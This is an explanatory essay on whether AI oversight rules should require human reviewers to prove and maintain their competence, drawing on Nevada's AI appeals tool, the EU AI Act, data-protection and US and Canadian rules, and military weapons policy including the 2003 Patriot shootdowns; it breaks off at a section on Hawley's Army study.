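# Should AI oversight rules require reviewers to prove and maintain their competence?

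## What human-oversight rules are for and what reviewer competence means

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system's outputs and has the power to question, change, override or stop them. Many laws and military policies now require such a reviewer when an AI system helps make serious decisions. Few require proof that the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one, or can still do so after years of relying on the system. Whether they should require this proof depends first on what the reviewer is there to do.

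Nevada's unemployment agency, the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), offers a fairly ordinary example. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. A new AI tool from Google reads the hearing record, checks it against the law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must sign. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and the referee's review could add 10 to 30 more. Without AI, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and overlooked some of the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said neither fault remained.

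The contract requires the tool to be right in 90 percent of cases, as judged by state workers. A tool that just meets that standard drafts 100 wrong rulings in every 1,000. Suppose one referee catches 80 of those 100 and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 sound drafts, while another signs everything. The first lets 20 wrong rulings through and the second lets through all 100, but in both cases the agency can truthfully report that a human reviewed every decision. The first referee has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejects) of 5 percent. Both rates are needed to describe a referee's performance, because one who rejected every draft would catch every error but be useless.

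Nevada's referees may well be careful. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), Nevada DETR's entry for a government technology award, stressed that referees "retain full authority and accountability" for each decision. It listed up to 75 percent faster turnaround and more consistent rulings among the results, but gave no figure for how often referees catch wrong drafts. Oversight is nominal when a human approves the outputs but there is no evidence that this person can detect errors. The term describes only the evidence, so a nominal overseer may still be very good.

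Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make a related distinction in causal terms. If a process cannot produce a decision until someone clicks "approve", that person is a gate in the process, whether or not they exercise judgment. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and is in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A person who must approve every case and does so without thinking is therefore a gate but not an overseer, even if the organisation formally assigns them that role.

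### What legislators expect of the reviewer

The most obvious reason to require a human reviewer is to catch errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and found that they rely on human oversight to guard against mistaken or biased outputs and to protect rights and dignity. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, though an official who approves everything satisfies the letter of these rules. Fourteen emphasise that a human must keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

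Protecting rights overlaps with catching errors but isn't quite the same. A claimant may want a human to hear her case because the rules fit her circumstances badly, and a reviewer needs skill to notice that. She may also want it because a ruling by machine alone seems degrading, and a reviewer with modest skill might meet that objection. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind, including correcting errors, giving reasons, bearing liability, slowing the process down and preserving jobs. They find that policymakers rarely say which one they want. The intended role matters for any proposal to test reviewers, because a person can slow a process down or preserve a job without detecting any errors.

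The reviewer is also there to carry responsibility. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, and control over their own actions. On this account, someone who meets these conditions and also intends to do the job properly is an effective overseer. A reviewer who cannot recognise a wrong decision fails the knowledge condition, so their signature gives the agency somebody to blame without protecting the claimant. People also seem to notice when they lack some of these conditions. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one.

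People can be formally blamed even when these conditions are not met. Crootof and colleagues recount the 2017 collision of the US destroyer John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system let steering control pass from one station to another, and displayed the change in type so small that neither helmsman realised what had happened. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. If legislators want a reviewer who can fairly answer for a decision, they need one who was able to see what was wrong with it, and that depends on competence.

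### Three ways to miss an error

A reviewer may let a wrong draft through because she does not know the current situation, because she defers to the machine, or because she has lost the skill to judge the draft. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes these failures, which need different remedies.

A referee who opens the draft without having read the hearing transcript lacks situation awareness, the human-factors term for understanding what is happening in the system being supervised. If the tool has left out a document, even an expert employment lawyer would miss it. A better display of the file, an alert when the tool has skipped something, and time to catch up would help the referee, but re-examining her on the law would not.

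A referee who has read everything and could have written the right ruling herself may still go along with a wrong draft if she reads it before forming her own view. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. It affects experts as well as novices. State senator Skip Daly described something similar when he said of the Nevada tool, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Sterz and colleagues discuss remedies such as showing reviewers the system's output only after they have formed their own view, or confronting them with system errors during training.

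Skill decay, the loss of ability through lack of practice, is slower and harder to see. A referee who has not reasoned through an appeal from scratch for five years may read the whole file, distrust the draft, and still not find the mistake. Unaided detection, the share of errors a reviewer finds without the automated aid, measures this loss directly, and the natural remedy is practice.

A single test will not distinguish these cases. A referee who has forgotten unemployment law would fail a written exam on it, but one who defers would pass. A seeded error, a known error planted among ordinary cases, could expose any of the three failures but would not show which one had occurred. An employer who responds to every missed error with a refresher course will often be addressing the wrong problem.

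### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, is the classic account of skill decay under automation. It begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not automate, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

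Taking over requires skill, and skill fades with disuse. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced again after a long spell of monitoring. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than usual.

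Bainbridge's argument about mental skills is closer to the Nevada case. She argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on the results. If classroom teaching doesn't include practical exercises, they won't understand the material well or remember it. She also worried that the damage would be delayed, because the first people to monitor an automated plant were its former manual operators, who had skills their successors would never acquire. Nevada's referees learned to decide appeals before the tool arrived, but Nevada DETR recommends the tool for "onboarding" new staff, who may learn the work from the drafts they are supposed to check.

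To maintain operators' skill, Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control or, failing that, practice on a simulator. But she did not think practice would solve everything. She treated knowledge of the plant's current state as separate from long-term skill, and noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. She also argued that if an organisation installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for a decision, and then asks a human to judge whether the computer decided well, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

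This argument comes from process control, and some of it concerns physical skills such as timing. We need evidence to tell how far it applies to people who review documents, scans or computer code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think it also applies to people overseeing AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They summarize the effect as "oversight degrades the overseer".

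Gan and Gan add an economic reason to expect the problem to get worse as the tools improve. In their model, extra human skill adds less while a better automated checker is working, so an organisation that minimises its costs pays for less practice. In one numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 percent of errors on a normal day, and the one with the weakest detects 86.8 percent. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the best checker detects 21.5 percent, and the one with the weakest detects 75.0 percent. These figures come from chosen assumptions, not from measurements of a real workforce. They show how good results with the machine running could hide a loss of skill, even where managers foresee the loss and nobody is careless.

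### Knowledge, authority and time

A competent reviewer knows both the subject and how the AI system fails. For a referee, the subject is unemployment law and the weighing of testimony. A referee who knows that the tool has cited the wrong statute and skipped documents before will check for those errors first, while an equally good lawyer who doesn't know this may spend her ten minutes editing the prose.

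In a workshop study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests in their own fields. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using an understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it should not have awarded. The study did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors.

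Adding a second reviewer does not correct for missing knowledge. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) regard the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight, and they note that further review can reduce slips but cannot make up for a lack of understanding. Nevada plans to involve two state workers in its process, but if neither knows that a statute has changed, both will sign off despite the error.

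Reviewers' authority and time come from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. In Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*, Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services said the appeals tool would save the hoped-for time only "if the review is very cursory". The reported timings support this for simple appeals, since drafting takes five minutes and review at least ten, while the quickest cases previously took ten minutes in total. An opinion article in The Nevada Independent compares the tool with systems at US health insurers, where, it says, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denied claim. Those reviewers had medical degrees, so a rule that tested their competence but ignored their workload would have certified them without improving their work.

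### Five steps of proof

Human-oversight rules differ in how much evidence of competence they require. We can rank them on five levels, using the Nevada referee as the example.

| Step | What the rule requires | What would satisfy it in Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Presence | A human takes part in the decision. | A referee signs each draft. |
| 2. Stated competence | The human must be competent, but the rule names no test. | The agency assigns people it considers qualified. |
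| 3. Recorded training | The organisation keeps a record of the reviewer's training. | A certificate shows that the referee took a course on the tool. |
| 4. Demonstrated competence | The reviewer shows skill on a test or in assessed work. | Before starting, the referee finds a set share of seeded errors without rejecting too many sound drafts. |
| 5. Maintained competence | The reviewer shows that skill again at intervals, stops work if it has lapsed, and returns under supervision. | The referee repeats the test every year. One who fails practises under a colleague before signing alone again. |

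Current AI law mostly requires only the lower steps. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act places only one explicit oversight duty on organisations that use high-risk systems, which is to assign competent people with the necessary training and authority. That is close to step 2. Step 3 is easier to enforce, since an inspector can ask for the certificate. But *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) calls such procedure "a poor proxy" for the ability to override a system, and Bainbridge's point about classroom teaching suggests why. Step 5 is familiar outside AI. American reactor operators, for instance, must pass an operating test every year.

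The ladder ranks rules by the evidence they require, and a higher step does not guarantee a better reviewer. An agency could satisfy step 4 with a pass mark so low that everybody clears it. A conscientious employer might test its staff every month even under a rule that only requires a reviewer to be present. The higher steps also require more examiners and more practice time, and they take more reviewers off the job for failing.

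## What AI law now requires of the human reviewer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes the reviewer's role in more detail than most AI laws. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa also require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but in less specific terms, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025). The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control, but not systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 binds the provider, which develops the system, and Article 26 binds the deployer.

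### Five abilities without a pass mark

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), illustrates Article 14 with an official who approves or corrects an AI system's proposal for how much aid to pay a family. Under Article 14(4), as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, that official should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions, stay aware that she may come to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. She should also be able to disregard or reverse a proposed amount, and to stop the system safely.

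The list sets no standard for how well she must do any of this. An official who catches two out of ten wrong amounts and one who catches nine could both claim to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

The duty also falls on the provider, which must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could probably comply by supplying a clear display, an accurate manual and a working stop button, even if the official assigned to oversee the system never reads the manual.

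The ability concerning automation bias is the least demanding of the five, since the official only has to "remain aware" of the tendency. People can know that they over-rely on a machine and still do it. An inspector would also struggle to check whether an official is aware of the tendency. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* lists effective oversight among the requirements that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

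*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes Article 14 as a capability standard and argues that the capability "is invisible in the output and decays precisely when the system is good". Suppose the Spanish system proposes the right amount for 95 families in 100. An official who studies every file and an official who approves every proposal without reading the file will make the same 95 correct decisions. They differ only in the other five, and nobody knows in advance which five those are.

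Article 14(5) requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, which matches people at a distance against a database of faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. How much the second check helps depends on whether the reviewers judge independently. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), but if the second simply follows the first, the figure stays at 20 percent. If both are poor at comparing faces and each confirms 90 percent of false matches, two independent checks still let 81 percent through. The rule therefore relies on the reviewers' competence but provides no way to measure it.

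EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement where it considers it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, areas where a false match may lead to someone losing their liberty.

### The deployer's duty to choose competent people

Outside biometric identification, the Act addresses the reviewer's own skill in Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article doesn't define "necessary". Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so they initially decide who is competent and how to find out.

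Article 26 does not specify what share of errors a reviewer must catch or how often the deployer should check this, although it sets time limits for other duties. Deployers must keep a system's logs for at least six months, and police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect must generally request authorisation within 48 hours.

Companies often have little evidence that they meet this duty. Sharma, who has run readiness assessments for about a dozen organisations, writes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight. Sharma would rather see a named reviewer, the extent of that person's authority, the events that trigger an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This would be much better evidence, but a company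 could provide all of it without learning whether the reviewer can spot a mistake.

A deployer can't escape these duties by appointing an excellent reviewer. The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes their position that adding a human reviewer "has no effect on the classification" of a system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports a narrower position, that adding a reviewer does not remove a system from the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot overturn the output. That reading might let a company with effective reviewers argue that its system is not high-risk, but the quoted wording rules that out.

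The exemptions depend on what the system does. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a tool that only refers a person to relevant data may qualify as "preparatory", while one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation does not. How often a company tests its reviewers therefore does not affect its legal class.

### Article 4 before and after the Omnibus

The Act also contains a general duty about staff knowledge that covers every kind of AI system. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, and in its original form it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) observed that the Act gave little detail about what compliance would involve. The law firm CMS, in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*,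 read the original duty as requiring tailored training and guidance, but not tests or certificates.

In July 2026 the EU weakened even this duty when the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced the text of Article 4. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but a new sentence says they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and a board of national representatives must adopt recommendations.

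Under the new wording, a company that offers its staff a sensible training course has probably complied, even if they learn nothing from it. Under the old wording, it might then have had to explain why it regarded their AI literacy as sufficient. Lawmakers made the change largely to spare smaller firms a compliance burden, according to recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

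The amendment leaves Article 26(2) in place. The new sentence begins with "This obligation", which refers to the literacy duty in Article 4, and recital 8 discusses no other article. The think tank interface, writing about the provisional agreement in May 2026, concluded that organisations deploying high-risk systems would still have to maintain human oversight and train the staff who operate the systems. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* likewise found that the high-risk obligations had not changed "in any material respect". An employer therefore doesn't have to guarantee that any particular clerk understands chatbots, but it must still assign a competent person to oversee a high-risk hiring system.

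The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing were due to start on 2 August 2026 but have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in service before the applicable date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although Mayer Brown considers the position of public authorities unclear. A private company that installs a hiring tool in 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to provide a competent reviewer under Article 26(2).

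### Guidance and a draft standard

A harmonised standard could supply the detail that the Act lacks. Such standards give providers technical solutions for meeting their obligations. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including human oversight. The work ran late, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

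*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) appeared in draft in August 2026. The contents list of the edition from DIN, Germany's standards institute, includes clauses on "testing for automation bias" and "manual reviewer competency requirements". The competency clause is in the part on remote biometric identification. For high-risk systems in general, the nearest heading concerns training material. DIN took public comments until 7 October 2026, and the wording may still change. Even a demanding final text would affect most reviewers indirectly, through the systems providers build and the instructions they write.

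The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 deals with classification and does not yet cover the duties themselves. HumanXAI (2026) reported that the consultation also invited views on future guidelines about those duties.

AESIA's guide, published in December 2025, comes closest to a test. It recommends that the system include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In the family-aid example, the system proposes an amount out of line with the family's income and needs. The official has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range. The provider supplies this mode for test environments only, because a deliberate error in live work could lead to a real mistake. The deployer runs it before launch and again as a training exercise.

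AESIA also wants an evaluation to accompany training. In its other example, a smart insulin pump, the evaluation is continuous, with special attention when a new version of the system is introduced. An organisation that followed all this would be near step 4 of the ladder, and perhaps on the way to step 5. But the guide isn't legally binding, and it sets no target detection rate or limit on false alarms. It also prescribes no consequence for an official who misses every forced error.

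### Meaningful involvement in data-protection law

Until the high-risk rules apply, European organisations face more immediate pressure from data-protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If a human is meaningfully involved, the decision isn't "solely" automated and Article 22 doesn't apply.

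Having a human reviewer does not change a system's classification under the AI Act, but a genuine reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. An organisation therefore has a strong reason to say that its reviewer is genuine, and a regulator has a reason to doubt it.

In guidance first issued in 2017, the EU's data-protection authorities said that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. A bank clerk who almost always follows the score may therefore do little to keep the process outside Article 22. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch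 (2025) lists the belief that automation does not influence human judgment among the flawed assumptions about human oversight.

In Britain, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act sets no qualification for the human reviewer. In its guidance on AI, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects reviewers to play an active part, to weigh the system's recommendation against other factors, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. It also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have assessed its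 outputs.

It is easy to count how often a reviewer agrees with an AI tool, but the count becomes a poor measure of the reviewer's work as the tool improves. If the tool is right 90 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 900 of 1,000 cases, while a reviewer who approves everything agrees in all 1,000, so an auditor would see the difference. If the tool is right 99.9 percent of the time, the perfect reviewer agrees in 999 cases and the two records are almost identical. To tell the reviewers apart, an auditor would then need to plant errors for them to catch or find other evidence of how they work.

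California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement more exactly. Its rules on automated decision-making apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The first condition concerns competence, but a business can assert that its reviewer meets it without ever testing them.

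In *The red flag for AI*, Palmer finds four elements common to rules of this kind: the review comes before the decision takes effect, and the reviewer has authority, competence and some independence from the output. An outsider can check three of these fairly easily from records. A log shows when the review took place, a job description shows what the reviewer may change, and case notes may show whether the reviewer looked at the evidence. There is no similar record of competence unless somebody tests for it.

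Colorado's 2024 AI law provided for people to appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible, but set no qualifications for the reviewer. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, while critics pressed for a rewrite. What businesses in Colorado finally have to do may therefore differ from the 2024 text.

### Training duties for government staff

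Two sets of rules for public servants go further on training. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on US federal agencies' use of AI. AI counts as "high-impact" under the memorandum when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that the people operating such systems have sufficient training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks.

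The memorandum requires "assessment", which makes it stricter than Article 26(2), at least on paper. An agency that only handed out course certificates would struggle to argue that it had assessed anyone. But the memorandum sets no common test or pass mark, so one agency might use planted errors while another uses a ten-question quiz. Agencies had a year to adopt the required practices. They must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet them, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

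Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more training for federal systems whose decisions have more serious effects. It sorts systems into four levels, from Level I, where effects are brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. Level II requires documentation on the system's design and functions, and Level III adds training courses that staff must complete. At Level IV, the courses must recur, and the department must have a way to verify that staff have completed them.

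The Canadian rule is unusual in recognising that the effects of one round of training may not last. But the department verifies only that the training was completed, so an immigration officer who takes the course every year would satisfy the training requirement even if they could no longer assess a file without the system's help.

### Licences and engineering qualifications

Some rules rely on a profession's definition of competence instead of setting their own. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to assess whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may do so, and that reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history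 and circumstances.

This is stricter than Article 26(2), and an inspector can check whether the reviewer holds a licence. The requirement to match the reviewer to the clinical issue also matters, because a dermatologist might be a poor judge of a request for heart surgery. The law concentrates the clinician's effort on refusals, the decisions most likely to hurt a patient.

A medical licence shows that a doctor once passed demanding exams, but not that they know how a particular insurer's software goes wrong or that they will disagree with it at the end of a long shift. The insurance doctors who reportedly spent little more than a second on each denied claim were qualified too. SB 1120 addresses that problem with a duty to consider the individual patient, which is harder to enforce than the licence requirement.

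Germany took a similar approach to driverless vehicles. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving lets certain vehicles operate without a driver in approved areas, provided that a "technical supervisor" can deactivate the vehicle remotely and authorise manoeuvres it proposes. If roadworks block a lane, for example, the vehicle may stop and suggest a way round, which the supervisor can approve or refuse. The implementing regulation requires the supervisor to have a driving licence and a technical qualification in a relevant field, such as mechanical or electrical engineering. The manufacturer must offer training on how the vehicle works and what the supervisor must do.

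The supervisor therefore starts the job with knowledge of both machines and roads, which few other AI laws require of a reviewer. But an engineering diploma is indirect evidence that someone can look at a camera feed, quickly understand an unfamiliar scene and recognise a bad proposal, as the job requires. A bus driver with twenty years' experience might do this better than a recent graduate.

### Where each law stands on the ladder

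Professional qualifications don't fit neatly into the five steps. They demonstrate competence in a subject, which is step 4, but a reviewer also needs to know how the AI system fails. SB 1120 and the German rules require much less of that knowledge, so the table splits their placement. None of the laws reaches step 5, because none requires a recurring test of whether the reviewer still finds the system's errors.

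| Law or rule | What it requires of the reviewer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | A human hears the appeal, where technically feasible. | 1 |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 as amended | Employers support AI literacy but guarantee no level for any individual. | Below 2 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4) | The provider designs the system so that overseers can understand, question and stop it. | 2 |
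| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a biometric match, with exceptions. | 2 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | The deployer chooses people with the necessary competence, training and authority. | 2 |
| GDPR Article 22, with its guidance | The reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. | 2 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Human involvement is "meaningful"; the regulator's guidance adds competence. | 1, or 2 with the guidance |
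| California's automated-decision rules | The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and can change the decision. | 2 |
| Canada's directive, Level IV | Staff repeat training courses, and the department verifies completion. | 3 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Operators receive sufficient training and assessment, which each agency defines. | 3, or 4 if the agency tests skill |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed clinician competent in the relevant field decides on refusals. | 4 for medicine, 1 for AI errors |
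| Germany's technical-supervisor rules | The supervisor holds a technical qualification and a driving licence. | 4 for engineering and driving, at most 3 for the vehicle's AI |

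## What weapons policy requires of the operator

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main American rules on autonomy in weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In weapons policy, the reviewer is the operator, and how much the operator reviews depends on the kind of weapon.

A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

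How a weapon is classified can depend as much on orders as on engineering. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether it strikes. If the military chooses to leave that decision to a person, it presumably expects them to catch mistakes the drone would make.

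### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires designers to build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. A gun that protects a ship on the open sea may need less human attention for each shot than a drone over a city.

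*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as allowing a human to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that might then operate autonomously. The phrase does not require a human to control the weapon by hand.

The judgment may therefore come before launch, when a commander has to predict what a weapon will do later, in conditions that may change. This takes a different skill from that of the Nevada referee, who checks a finished draft for errors. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. A commander who had passed a test on recognising tanks in photographs might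 still not have foreseen this.

### Certifying the training

Paragraph 2.9.b(7) of the directive requires the military departments to certify that operators "have been trained" to exercise appropriate judgment and to use the weapon with care and within the law. Paragraph 2.9.b(8) also requires the departments to set up training and review it periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

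Under 4.1.d(1), a weapon must pass another check before the military first puts it into operational use. Three senior officials must verify that the training, controls and procedures for the weapon have "been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment.

All these duties concern the training. Suppose a department trains 200 operators on a new weapon, and a trial shows that people who have taken the course can operate the weapon properly. The department can certify all 200, even if 40 of them would not notice that the weapon had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile. The trial does not show that the course worked for everyone who took it.

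The directive sets no interval for retesting operators either. The departments must periodically review the course, but someone who took it in 2023 and has mostly watched a screen since can remain certified. Commanders must also be trained, but the certification requirement applies only to operators. For the individual operator, this is step 3 of the ladder, recorded training. The demonstration before fielding goes somewhat further, because somebody has to show that the training works.

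The rules are stricter about changes to the weapon. If its algorithms, missions or targets become substantially different from those the senior officials approved, the weapon needs a new review, which again covers training. But the directive does not expressly require the weapon's current operators to be retrained or retested. Their knowledge of how the old software failed may be a poor guide to the new version.

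Many weapons never go through the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, and also operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues explain that a law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about such a waiver within 30 days. The duty to certify operators' training still applies to exempt weapons, so it is the directive's main safeguard on their operators' competence.

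The armed services can fill part of the gap. The US Army puts the crews of its Patriot air-defence system through "gunnery tables", which lead up to simulated air battles scored by evaluators. A crew that passes has shown skill in assessed work, which is step 4, and regular recertification would come close to step 5. But the directive sets no common standard for these tests, so their value depends on what each service chooses to score. If the evaluators mainly reward firing quickly at real threats, a crew could pass without being tested on a friendly aircraft that the system has labelled as a missile.

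### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews faced that situation during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them and recommends which to engage. In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were under attack and fired in self-defence.

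The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had less information from other units.

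The crew had about a minute to decide. The board judged that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. It described the crew as fully trained, but found that their training had concentrated on generic threats and gave less attention to threats specific to Iraq and to recognising false alarms. It listed training as a contributing factor in the deaths. Despite these gaps, a department could have certified this crew in good faith under paragraph 2.9.b(7).

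The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed an enemy was about to fire and launched a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had falsely reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot personnel responded by bringing the launchers from standby to ready, without intending to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched. The personnel had given the order without understanding that it would make the system fire.

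The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. The board considered the system a substantial success against Iraqi missiles, but found that it operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

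### Hawley on control without expertise

After the shootdowns, the Army asked a team led by John Hawley to study the human factors involved. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades. He presented his conclusions to a wider audience in *Patriot Wars* (2017), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

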